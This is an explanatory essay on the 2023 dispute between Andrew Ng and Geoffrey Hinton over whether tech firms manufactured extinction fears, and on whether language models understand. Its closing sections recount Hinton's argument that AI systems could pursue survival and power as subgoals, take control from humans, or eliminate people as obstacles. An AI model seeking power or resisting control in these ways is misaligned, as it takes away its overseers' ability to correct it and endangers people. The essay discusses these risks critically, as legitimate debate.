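# Geoffrey Hinton's reply to Andrew Ng on whether big tech invented the fear of AI extinction

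## What did Ng claim, and what did Hinton answer?

In late October 2023, Andrew Ng and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known AI researchers, disagreed publicly about the source of the fear that AI could cause human extinction. Ng told an Australian newspaper that large technology companies were creating the fear to get rules that would hurt their competitors. Hinton replied on X, formerly Twitter, that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, and that this did not fit Ng's account.

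Hinton has worked on neural networks, mathematical models loosely based on the brain, since he was a graduate student at the University of Edinburgh in 1972. In 2013 Google bought the company he had started with two of his students, for $44 million according to Fortune (2023), and he then worked at Google part-time for a decade. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. Ng co-founded Google Brain, the company's deep-learning research team, and was later chief scientist of the AI group at the Chinese firm Baidu. He teaches at Stanford, co-founded the online-course company Coursera, and backs start-ups through his AI Fund. Hinton first came to Google as a summer intern at Google Brain, when Ng led the team, according to *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, an article in Ng's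 newsletter.

Extinction risk is the possibility that AI leads to the death of all humans. People often use the broader term "existential risk", which also covers a permanent loss of human control or potential. The systems at issue in 2023 were large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text and which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. OpenAI did not release the trained parameters of its best models. Other developers released open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download and run, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023. Nearly everyone at the time, including Ng, called this "open source".

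In this debate, licensing means requiring developers to get government permission before training or releasing a large AI model. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called for an agency to issue such licences. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) described the proposal as "impractical and anti-competitive". Behind that objection is a suspicion of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to benefit themselves and burden their competitors.

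### The statement of May 2023

Much of the talk about extinction went back to a 22-word sentence, the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. It ranks reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside "pandemics and nuclear war". It contains no argument or policy proposal and does not mention licensing.

Hinton is the first signatory and Bengio the second. The heads of three leading AI companies follow: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Microsoft's chief technology officer also signed. These names could support the idea of an industry campaign, but many other signatories have no AI product to protect, including the cryptographer Martin Hellman, the climate writer Bill McKibben and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe. Emad Mostaque signed as chief executive of Stability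 AI, which had become known for giving its image models away, so a wish to eliminate open-source competition would be an odd motive for him.

Ng did not sign, and wrote on Twitter at the time that he saw no "meaningful risk" of extinction from AI, according to Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no ‘meaningful risk’*.

### Ng's interview

The Australian Financial Review published John Davidson's interview with Ng on Monday 30 October 2023. The White House released an executive order on AI the same day, and Britain was about to host a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, so rules for large models were under debate.

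Ng said that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and are therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Lobbyists, he said, then use that fear as "a weapon" to argue for laws that would damage the open-source community. He had licensing laws in mind, which he said combined two bad ideas, that AI could wipe us out and that governments should impose "burdensome licensing requirements". SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) quotes him calling the combination a "massively, colossally dumb idea" that "would crush innovation".

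Ng's quoted remarks don't explain why a licence would hurt open source in particular, but Aswin Prabhakar, a policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, gave two reasons in TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*. He said that complying with strict rules costs money up front, which a large firm can afford and a start-up can't. He also said that holding open-source developers responsible for what strangers do with their tools would discourage people from contributing. The same article cited a memo, attributed to a Google researcher and leaked that May, which warned that open-source models were "quietly eating our lunch".

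The memo is decent evidence for Ng's opening premise, since it shows that somebody inside Google saw open models as a commercial threat. But a company that would gain from public fear isn't necessarily producing it, and Ng's accusation depends entirely on that inference, which he makes with the word "so". He named no company and, in the remarks that other outlets carried, pointed to no document or campaign. He became noticeably more careful when asked about Altman, who had been his student at Stanford. Hogg (2023), in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*, quotes him as saying "I can't read his mind", and then that many large companies "would find it convenient" not to face open-source language models, a much weaker claim than saying that they created the fear.

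Ng thought "thoughtful regulation" would be better than none, and he wanted it to include transparency from technology companies. But he thought having no rules would be better than having the ones many countries were heading towards. According to 80 Level's *Google Brain Founder*, he feared that AI companies would follow a "standard regulatory capture playbook" familiar from other industries.

### Did Ng say "lying"?

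Many readers met the interview through the word "lying", which is stronger than any of these. The newspaper's headline survives as the title of a Best of AI news digest entry, *Google Brain founder says big tech is lying about AI extinction danger* (2023). Business Insider's write-up also had "lying" in its headline at first, judging by a copy that Recruiting News Network posted on 30 October, *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are lying about the risks* (2023). A day later the story had a milder headline, *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023), but its first bullet point still described Big Tech as "lying about some AI risks". VentureBeat put "lying" in quotation marks, as though Ng had said it.

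Ng doesn't use the word "lie" in any of the sentences these outlets quote from him. His strongest quoted phrase is "creating fear". Lying means saying something you don't believe, but a company can spread fear for profit even if its executives believe what they say.

"Creating fear" could mean that companies made up the fear of extinction (the claim of invention), or that they promote, for their own benefit, a fear that other people sincerely hold (the claim of exploitation). Ng also believes that AI poses no meaningful risk of extinction (the claim of falsehood). Whether he is right about that doesn't depend on whether the companies are honest or cynical.

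### The letter of 25 October

Ng had written about motives more carefully a few days before the interview appeared. His letter *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, dated 25 October 2023, opened a Halloween issue of his newsletter, The Batch. He wrote that he had sought out people who worried about extinction and asked them how it would happen. Some described a bad actor using AI to build a bioweapon. Others feared that an AI system would wipe humans out inadvertently, much as humans have driven other species extinct without noticing. He found the arguments "frustratingly vague" and little more than "it could happen". He said he couldn't disprove them, just as he couldn't prove that radio signals from Earth won't bring hostile aliens.

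Ng wrote that he did not doubt that many of the people worried about AI were sincere, but that others had "a significant financial incentive to spread fear". He said that individuals get attention and speaking fees, nonprofits raise money to fight "the phantoms that they've conjured", and legislators collect campaign contributions by acting tough on technology companies.

That list does not include companies. In the next paragraph, Ng writes that some company lobbyists are trying to persuade policymakers that AI is dangerous enough to need licences. This is a claim that they exploit the fear, and a fairly ordinary observation about lobbying. If the letter accuses anyone of inventing the fear, it is the nonprofits. Someone who knew only the interview would have formed a harsher view of the companies than Ng expressed in the letter that same month.

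On 31 October Ng advertised the letter on X, writing that his "greatest fear for the future of AI" was that "overhyped risks (such as human extinction)" would let lobbyists win rules that suppress open source. VentureBeat attributed those words to the newsletter, but they come from the X post, not the letter. LeCun quoted the post approvingly, so its text survives in a collection of his posts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

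### Hinton's post

Hinton posted a two-sentence reply the same day, 31 October 2023. He said Ng was claiming that the idea of extinction from AI "is a big-tech conspiracy". He then offered "a datapoint that does not fit this conspiracy theory", which was that he "left Google so that [he] could speak freely about the existential threat".

"Conspiracy" is Hinton's word. Ng's quoted sentences describe companies that share an interest and act on it, which they could do without talking to one another. Hinton also described the idea itself as Big Tech's supposed invention. This is the strongest version of the claim, and it covers everyone who holds the idea, including Hinton. He had some grounds for this reading in the interview, where Ng spoke of "creating fear" and the headline went further, but hardly any in the letter, since Ng had written there that many of the people he disagreed with were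 sincere.

Hinton's post did not address the half of Ng's argument about lobbyists, licences and open source. Elon Musk, who commented on Ng's remarks the same day, did. SiliconANGLE quotes him saying that the danger lay in supercomputer clusters costing billions, "not some startup in a garage". If that is right, a rule could in principle bind the largest developers and exempt the small ones. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, sided with Ng and told Hinton that he was "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted open research banned.

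The press soon made the quarrel more personal than Ng had. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (1 November 2023) noted that Ng "didn't name names", but listed Hinton, Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Bengio among those who had "pushed this line".

None of the outlets that reported Hinton's post carried a direct answer to it from Ng. VentureBeat reported that Ng posted a photograph of himself at a recent party for Hinton's retirement from Google. The same article included LeCun's picture of himself with Hinton and Bengio, captioned with a reminder that people who disagree can "still be good friends". LeCun probably posted it before the dispute, because it appears well below the posts about the dispute in the Hugging Face collection, which runs from newest to oldest. Despite these friendly posts, Ng and Hinton were both in another argument on X before the end of November,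 over whether deep learning understands anything and how to regulate AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described it as a heavyweight bout in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*.

### Ng's restatement in December

Ng came closest to a considered reply on 6 December 2023, when he took part in a US Senate forum on the risks of AI. In the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he repeated that some of the people promoting the fear are sincere, but this time he put large companies first among those with something to gain. He wrote that they are "interested in hyping up fear" to get licensing or reporting rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. "Hyping up" better describes exploiting an existing fear than inventing one.

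He also put numbers on the claim of falsehood, for one scenario over the next 100 years. He gave less than 1 chance in 1,000 that a leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity. He gave less than 1 in 100 that other leading systems then fail to spot it and stop it, and less than 1 in 100 that it gains the means to kill everyone. Taking each figure at its upper limit and multiplying,

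1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

per century, or one such extinction in about a billion years.

Ng acknowledged that the calculation was hypothetical and its assumptions debatable. He defended the first figure partly by citing what "today's advanced AI systems" already know about human wishes, which is weak evidence for a forecast that runs to the 2120s. Multiplying the figures is also valid only if each later one still holds once the earlier steps have happened. A system that was already pursuing such a goal, undetected by its builders, would presumably be better than most at hiding from other systems too.

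## Does Hinton's departure from Google count against Ng's claim?

In his post, Hinton cites his departure from Google as evidence that big tech didn't make up the threat. This rests on the unstated premise that people don't quit a company to spread a story that the company, or its industry, invented. How strong the argument is depends on which of Ng's claims Hinton was answering.

Hinton's departure counts fairly strongly against the claim that big tech invented the fear. If the companies had made it up, a Google vice president who knew that would have had no reason to warn anybody, and so no need to resign. One who didn't know, and believed the story, could have repeated it while still at Google, since his employer would have been telling it too.

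A campaign could still have misled Hinton, but he doesn't mention one in his own account of how he became worried. He gave that account on 3 May 2023 at EmTech Digital, a conference run by MIT Technology Review, and a machine transcript is available as Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*. He said he had changed his mind over the previous few months, while comparing how digital systems learn with how brains do. If 10,000 copies of a model are each trained on different data, they can average the changes to their connections so that every copy has what all of them learned, whereas people have to pass knowledge on slowly, in words. He added that a professor he thought highly of had urged him to speak out.

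Hinton had better evidence than his resignation but left it out of the post. In June 2025 he said on the podcast The Diary of a CEO that other people had recognised the danger 20 years earlier and that he had been slow to see it (The Singju Post, 2025). DeepMind was founded in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, so neither company originated the idea.

Hinton's departure doesn't count against the claim that big tech exploits the fear of extinction. A company that wants licensing rules can use a sincere warning as easily as an insincere one, and probably more easily, because people trust it. Hinton's resignation could even have made his warning more useful to such a company.

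A resignation can show that someone believes in a danger, but it doesn't disprove the claim that the fear is false, because people have quit jobs over dangers that weren't there. Lazarus (2023) reported in *The godfather of AI* that Hinton had been unable to sleep for months, which also suggests he meant what he said, but Ng had already granted that many of the worried were sincere. Hinton told The Diary of a CEO that he often puts the chance of AI wiping people out at 10 to 20 percent, but that this was "just gut".

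### Putting numbers on it

The difference between these claims is easier to see with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a piece of evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if a rival explanation is true. The numbers here are made up for illustration.

Say that a leading researcher at a large AI company has a 0.05 chance of resigning in order to warn the public if the companies invented the fear, and a 0.5 chance if researchers reached the worry themselves. Then

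0.5 / 0.05 = 10

and the resignation favours the second explanation tenfold. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now put invention at 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. Someone who started out 90 percent sure of invention should drop to about 47 percent, which is a large move but leaves the question open.

If Hinton's resignation has a probability of 0.3 whether or not companies are exploiting the fear of extinction by promoting it for their own benefit, the likelihood ratio is 1. A reader who was 60 percent sure that they were exploiting it should still be 60 percent sure.

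How much Hinton's departure counts against Ng's claim that the fear is false depends on how often experts like Hinton are right when they are worried enough to quit. Nobody has a track record at predicting human extinction, and Ng and LeCun, who know the same technology, weren't worried.

So the argument works against one of the three claims, and the tenfold figure depends heavily on the 0.05. That number is low only if Hinton gave up something substantial in order to warn people.

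### Why Hinton left

The New York Times first reported Hinton's departure on Monday 1 May 2023. Hinton told the paper that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology, according to Fortune, and that he had left to speak freely about the dangers of AI. That night he posted a correction on Twitter, because he thought the article implied that he had left to criticise Google. He wrote that he had left to talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had acted very responsibly. Startup Daily's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton pulls the pin with Google* (2023) quoted the correction just after telling readers that he had quit to speak without Google's executives "breathing down his neck".

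Two days later, at EmTech Digital, Hinton gave his age as his first reason for leaving. He was 75, his memory was worse, he forgot things when he programmed, and "it was time to retire". His second reason was that he had changed his mind about digital intelligence. *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, in Ng's own newsletter, also reports the first reason, quoting Hinton as "too old to do technical work". On 5 May, Hinton told Bennett and Cuevas of PBS NewsHour that he could have spoken freely while he was at Google, but that people who work for a company "tend to self-censor".

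Hinton's age was therefore publicly known as a reason for his departure nearly six months before he answered Ng, but his post on X doesn't mention it. He gave it more prominence in later interviews. He told an interviewer from the University of Edinburgh (2024) that he had left "because I was old" and had used the opportunity to warn people. In 2025 he told The Diary of a CEO that retirement was the main reason, and that he had picked the exact date so that he could talk freely at the MIT conference. A month later, the host of One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025) introduced him as someone who had left Google partly to speak more freely. Kumar (2025), in *'The people who control AI are oligarchs'*, quotes Hinton as saying in that interview that the story of the honest scientist who had to leave in order to tell the truth is "a myth".

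These accounts don't contradict one another, but they change what Hinton's departure is evidence of. "I left Google so that I could speak freely" is a good explanation of why he left in the last days of April rather than, say, September, but a poor one of why he left at all. The evidence is then that Hinton retired at 75, in a week that was convenient, and spent his retirement warning people.

He also gave up less than the headlines suggested. He worked at Google half-time. He told The Diary of a CEO that he went there at 65 because he has a son with learning difficulties and needed several million dollars to make sure his son would never end up on the street. He had tried teaching an online course for Coursera, the company Ng co-founded, but it did not make him money. By 2023 he had presumably earned the several million he needed from Google.

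The illustrative numbers should change accordingly. A man of 75 is about as likely to retire whether or not companies invented the fear, so only Hinton's decision to spend his retirement warning people counts as evidence. The probability of that decision might be 0.2 if companies invented the fear, since a retired man risks little by repeating a fashionable worry, and 0.5 if researchers came to it themselves. The evidence still favors Hinton's side, but much less strongly, because the ratio falls from 10 to 2.5. A reader who began at even odds would now put the probability of invention at about 29 percent instead of 9.

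The fuller story helps Hinton in one respect. He told The Diary of a CEO that it didn't feel right to say things that would damage Google while he worked there, so he evidently expected talk of extinction to hurt the company. If Google had been spreading the fear for its own benefit, one of its best-known scientists would have had no need to hold back. Kumar quotes him as saying that you "can't take their money and then not be influenced" by the company's interests. Ng would agree with that, but Hinton thinks company money makes researchers play down the danger, while Ng thinks it encourages them to exaggerate it.

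Still, this is only evidence of what Hinton expected, and Google doesn't seem to have been alarmed. By his account, it encouraged him to stay and work on AI safety in any way he liked. In 2020, by contrast, it fired Timnit Gebru, a researcher on the harms of AI, after she refused to withdraw a paper on the risks of language models, including bias and environmental damage. The difference supports the claim of exploitation only slightly. It may mean that Google minded warnings about a distant catastrophe less than warnings about its current products, but offering Hinton safety research is not the same as offering to finance public alarm, and he was also a Turing Award winner who had no quarrel with the company.

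### The stake in Cohere

Hinton did not cut his financial ties to the industry. At EmTech Digital a reporter asked whether he would keep his investment in Cohere, a company that builds large language models. He said he would, partly because the people there were his friends, and because he thought the models would be very helpful. He said the thing to fix, at least for problems like unemployment, was politics. In 2025 he told The Diary of a CEO that his savings were all in shares, and that he spreads them between three Canadian banks in case of a cyberattack. He did not say which companies he owned shares in.

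Hinton's investment in Cohere means he did not walk away from AI entirely, and it is a reason to discount his testimony a little. It is less clear which way the investment would bias him, since strict rules might protect Cohere from newcomers or might burden it more than Google. If Hinton was trying to help his shares, he was contradicting Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, who evidently saw no advantage in the subject. According to DailyAI, Gomez said shortly before the Bletchley summit that existential risk was not a productive topic for public policy and that it distracted from more immediate dangers such as misinformation.

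### Sincere people and their allies

Ng's defenders can accept all of this and still defend most of his claim. They can reply that Hinton may be entirely sincere and still be useful to people who aren't.

LeCun had made this case before Hinton posted anything. On 29 October 2023 he told the physicist Max Tegmark that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were attempting regulatory capture, and that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to those who wanted open research banned. Two days later he told Hinton that he was "inadvertently helping" such people. By saying "inadvertently", LeCun accepted Hinton's point about sincerity but denied that it mattered.

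VentureBeat quotes LeCun as saying that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried" about existential risk, though wrong, and that a superiority complex led them to think AI was safe in their hands but not in the public's. This account abandons the claim that big tech invented the fear. It also makes exploiting the fear seem less cynical, because an executive who sincerely thinks that only a few careful companies should build powerful AI will lobby for much the same rules as one who only wants to get rid of competitors. If interests are grounds for suspicion, they apply to LeCun too, because his employer, Meta, stood to lose from rules against open models.

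Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, reached a similar view despite having opposite politics. In November 2023, she called belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" that Big Tech was using to promote its products and strengthen its position, according to Business Insider. Whittaker had organised Google employees against a Pentagon drone contract. She says the company pushed her out in 2019, while Google says she chose to leave. In May 2023, in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she called Hinton's interviews a "redemption tour" and said she hadn't seen him support Gebru and others who took real risks much earlier in their careers. Hinton had told CNN that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company, and Whittaker replied that this was true if the measure was personal ease.

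Whittaker's complaint about courage is fair, and it fits what Hinton later said about retirement, but it has no bearing on who invented the fear. Little policy follows from the claim that the fear is being exploited, because Ng wanted to protect developers from burdensome rules while Whittaker wanted to curb the power of the corporations. When PBS raised the charge that the fear distracts from harms already happening, Hinton said those harms were very important too, and that he wanted to add one more danger to the list.

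Economists have a standard model for alliances of this kind. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle wrote that as a government economist reviewing proposed regulations, he had expected companies to fight costly rules but found that some were afraid of losing them. His example is the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support them because they shut down the legal competition for one day a week. The two groups can support the same law without meeting or liking each other.

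Yandle returned to the model in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) and added that a lasting regulation usually needs both groups, because neither moral appeals nor money can get it passed alone. He also pointed out that Baptists might welcome a ban on Sunday drinking, but it would upset bootleggers, who want to limit competition, not consumption. His best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install costly scrubbers to clean its smoke, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States, because their western rivals had lost their advantage.

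Hinton is a Baptist in this model, and his resignation doesn't change that, because Baptists are sincere by definition. One way to look for bootleggers is to check which rules companies support. A company that was using the fear would favour rules about who may build or release an AI model, and resist rules that limit how much AI it can build itself.

The policies Hinton supported in October 2023 only partly suited such a company. A week before his reply to Ng, he, Bengio and 22 others had proposed that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which would have been expensive for Google. The version published the following year called for the heaviest scrutiny of the few most powerful systems, asked regulators to spare small, predictable ones, and said that governments must be ready to license exceptionally capable future systems. On open source, Hinton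 seemed to hold the view LeCun feared. The day he answered Ng, he also posted a sarcastic suggestion that people should "open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer".

### From motive to truth

Yandle's model explains how rules get passed, but not whether the Baptists are right about drink. In another of his examples, restrictions to protect the northern spotted owl in the early 1990s put more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest off limits to loggers. Lumber prices soared. The timber company Weyerhaeuser, which had land of its own, earned $86.6 million in a single quarter, 81 percent more than a year earlier, but those profits don't show how many owls were left.

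If an AI company's chief executive would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, because the warning is good for business, then the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1 and a listener should ignore it. The listener's estimate of the danger should stay what it was before the warning. Concluding that the danger isn't real takes a separate argument, such as Ng's complaint that nobody could tell him in any detail how the extinction would happen.

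Ng came close to saying this himself a year later. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, his Halloween letter in The Batch in October 2024, he listed reasons why people who know AI well might spread alarm. He repeated his 2023 complaints about lobbying and attention-seeking, and added that some entrepreneurs hint that their product could destroy the world so that investors will think it must be valuable. Others want to be saviours, or to attract customers to a business that helps AI companies comply with new rules.

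He then described a process that doesn't require anyone to be cynical, in which a person makes a mild statement about danger, gets praise for it, makes a stronger one, and then feels bound to stay consistent. This explains how a sincere person might go wrong better than anything in the 2023 interview, but it fits Hinton badly, since by his own account he worried for months before anyone praised him for it. It would apply just as well to a sceptic whose followers enjoy hearing that the danger is science fiction.

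After listing motives, Ng wrote that the motives behind any specific person's actions are "hard to guess", so he prefers to argue about what a policy would do, such as whether it would stifle open source. This is an odd conclusion to such a list, but it is right, and it would rule out his sentence about "creating fear" as firmly as it rules out Hinton's datapoint. He also encouraged people to be open about their own motives, and said that he strongly favours the AI community and open source, but didn't mention that he runs a fund that backs AI start-ups.

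## Did Hinton and Ng agree that language models understand, and why did they still disagree about risk?

Ng had spent months asking people how AI could cause extinction before he complained that nobody could tell him. On 7 June 2023, the week after Hinton signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, Ng promised in his letter *Existential Risk?* (2023) to talk to people who might be able to explain the danger, and to report back. He saw risks of bias, inaccurate outputs, lost jobs and concentrated power, but not of extinction. Still, he thought highly of some of the people who had signed the statement, including Hinton and Bengio, and felt "an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind".

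Hinton was one of them, and Ng shared a recording of their conversation that month. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*, both men wanted AI researchers to reach a consensus on the main threats, as climate scientists have on global warming. Hinton worried that as long as experts are divided, other people can "cherry-pick opinions that suit their agendas". He said policymakers will ask researchers for technical advice, so researchers should at least agree on some of the major threats and how urgent they are.

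The comparison with climate science was optimistic, because climate scientists had more than a century of temperature readings and nobody has a similar record for human extinction. But Hinton and Ng had in mind a narrower question that researchers might be able to settle first: whether chatbots understand what they are saying. Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* quotes Hinton telling Ng that some people clearly believe they do, while others believe "they are just stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability without grasping what the words mean. The two men hoped that a shared view on understanding would bring researchers closer together on risk.

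Analytics India Magazine does not always make clear whether Hinton or Ng is speaking, but Ng gave his own view later that summer in another letter, *Does AI Understand the World?* (2023). He wrote that he and Hinton had agreed that language models understand the world, and that he was comfortable saying so "to some extent". He added that there is no widely accepted scientific test for whether a system really understands or only appears to, so he regarded the question as philosophy.

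Hinton goes much further than that. On 27 October 2023, four days before he answered Ng on X, he suggested that chatbots may even be capable of subjective experience, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. In June 2025 he appeared on stage with Nick Frosst, a former protégé who co-founded Cohere. *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* (Kalvapalle, 2025) reported that Hinton put language models quite close to humans in consciousness, while Frosst put them somewhere between a rock and a tree. Ng made no such claim in his letter, where he wrote that there are no tests for consciousness or sentience either.

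### How Hinton gets from features to understanding

Hinton and Ng also had different reasons for their shared conclusion. Hinton's reason is the way a language model predicts the next word.

The model first turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. These numbers record how strongly the word has various features, such as being alive or being edible, and words with similar meanings get similar numbers. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, Hinton said you can only tell whether two symbols are the same or different, whereas embeddings also show how similar things are.

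The features then interact, so each word's numbers change depending on the words around it. Current models do this with a mechanism called attention, which relates the words in a sentence to each other however far apart they are, as R&D World explains. The model uses the adjusted features to assign a probability to every possible next word. During training, an algorithm compares these predictions with the word that actually came next and adjusts both the features and their interactions to reduce the error.

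The word "bat" shows why the interactions matter. Imagine a model with just two features, animal and baseball. On its own, "bat" could be either, so it starts at (0.5, 0.5). Say that "cave" is (0.8, 0) and "pitcher" is (0.1, 0.9). In the sentence "Deep in the cave, the bat spread its", a very simple model might average the numbers for "bat" and "cave":

½ × (0.5, 0.5) + ½ × (0.8, 0) = (0.65, 0.25)

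The animal feature is now much larger, so "wings" is a likely next word. In "The pitcher stared at the bat", averaging with "pitcher" gives (0.3, 0.7) instead, so words about baseball should be more likely to come next. Real models use thousands of numbers for each word, repeat the mixing many times, and learn their features from text without anyone naming them.

A program that only counted which words occur together could also connect "cave", "bat" and "wings", if they appeared together often enough in its text. It would do badly with "Deep in the grotto, the pipistrelle spread its", because those words might never have appeared together in that text. A language model could still predict "wings", because "grotto" shares most of its features with "cave", and "pipistrelle" shares most of its features with "bat" in the animal sense.

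In the conversation with Ng, Hinton acknowledged that statistics play a crucial role, but he complained that people who call language models "just statistics" tend to imagine the counting program. He said that creating features and letting them interact "goes beyond mere statistics; it involves understanding", and that our brains do something similar.

Most of this describes how the models work. Calling it "understanding" is contentious and depends on Hinton's claim about brains. If people understand a sentence by activating features and letting them interact, it would be odd to deny that a machine doing the same thing understands it. But if human understanding needs something more, the argument shows only that the models predict well.

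### Parrots and board games

In November 2023, Marcus wrote that Hinton "doesn't have a real argument on understanding, just an intuition". That criticism is about right for the last step of Hinton's argument but too harsh on the rest, since the features do explain how a model handles sentences that nobody has written before.

Emily Bender, the linguist who co-wrote the 2021 paper on stochastic parrots, defended a more specific objection in a March 2025 debate with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, described in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025). She said that people using language draw on the situation and on cues from the speaker, while a language model learns only from the form of the words. Readers supply the meaning in its output. This is a problem for Hinton's argument, because the features come from text too. A model might capture everything about how "bat" relates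 to other words and still have no connection to any actual bat. Bubeck replied, weakly, that understanding is "in the eye of the beholder" and that benchmarks don't show it.

Ng had a better reply to Bender in the Othello-GPT experiment, which was his main reason for saying that language models understand. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "d3 c5 f6", without giving it the rules or any description of the board. It learned to predict plausible next moves, and the researchers found a representation of where the pieces were in its internal activity. They could also change how the model played by altering that representation, according to The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* The model had therefore learned something about the board from text alone.

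The researchers were more cautious than Ng. They compared their model to a crow that had overheard many games of Othello, and did not say whether the crow "understands".

Later work has strengthened the Othello result without settling how far it extends. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard repeated the experiment with seven language models and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99 percent accuracy without supervision, and the different models had learned similar features. However, when Keyon Vafa looked for a map of Manhattan inside a model that could navigate the city, he found that the model was in effect making up a new map at every turn, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025). "It just didn't really have any kind of conception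 of Manhattan," he said. He thinks AI memorises a huge number of rules and applies them as best it can, which usually looks purposeful but occasionally fails.

Othello is an easy case because the list of moves determines the position of every piece, whereas text about the real world leaves most things out. The Manhattan model also isn't representative of the best chatbots of 2026, so I'm not very confident that either result applies to them.

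*LLMs and World Models, Part 1* lists the rival explanations for what language models do: approximate retrieval of memorised text, many brittle shortcuts, or robust models of the world. One chatbot could easily use all three on different subjects, so Ng's "to some extent" fits the evidence better than Hinton's stronger claims.

### Why agreeing didn't help

Hinton and Ng hoped that agreeing on whether language models understand would help bring researchers together. The two of them did agree on that question, but they still disagreed about risk. Six months later, Ng told the Senate forum "I just don't get it" when discussing extinction.

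Marcus, by contrast, wrote in *AI risks, short-term and long* in May 2023 that he and Hinton still differed on the technical details but had both come to think the risk was serious. So people can agree about either understanding or danger without agreeing about both.

One reason is that understanding could make an AI system either more dangerous or safer. A system that understands the world is better at achieving its goals, including ones people don't want it to achieve. It is also better at working out what people mean by their instructions.

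Ng relied on the second effect in his Senate statement. He gave the example of a rogue system that is asked to reduce carbon emissions and decides that the best way is to wipe out humanity. He thought this very unlikely, because advanced systems were "already smart enough to know" that people want them to obey the law and not cause harm.

Hinton uses almost the same example, and he concedes much of Ng's point. In September 2026, he said that a moderately intelligent system told to reduce carbon dioxide might conclude that it should get rid of people, but that a "really smart" one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

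Hinton doesn't accept that a system will do what people want just because it knows what they want. "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them," he said of current systems, and he thinks we would be safer if their main concern were our well-being. A good con artist understands his victims very well but doesn't act for their good. We can't tell from the features or the Othello board what a system will try to do, so Hinton needs further premises to argue that systems that understand could cause extinction.

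### Hinton's further premises

Hinton starts with the least controversial part of his case, that digital systems have an advantage in learning because copies of one model can pool what each of them learns. According to MIT Sloan, he has also said that language models have far fewer connections than a human brain yet know a thousand times as much.

In Toronto in October 2023, Hinton said he expected these systems to become "much, much more intelligent than people ever were". He thought they would learn more from video, and learn faster if they could handle physical objects. His best guess was that they would take over, though he hoped he was wrong. But Ng said in August 2026 that people have a "massive amount of context" that AI lacks, and that he saw no plausible way for it to catch up for many decades (Buntz, 2026, *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*).

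Hinton's last premise concerns subgoals, which a system pursues because they help it achieve the goal it was given. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running and has more control over its surroundings, so a system could seek survival and power without anyone building in a desire for them. Hinton said that a system much smarter than us would often "take control away from us because that's the way to get stuff done".

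This argument supports a loss of human control better than it supports extinction. A system that had taken over might leave people alone, or even like having them around. The philosopher Jennifer Nagel raised that possibility at the Toronto talk, pointing out that she could be interesting to talk to without being smarter than the listener, as long as she knew something the listener didn't. Extinction would also require people to be in the system's way. If a superintelligent system saw us as an obstacle, Hinton told Channel 4 News in November 2026, "It could easily get rid of us." *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) quotes him as saying that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind, but that a lot could still be done to prevent it.

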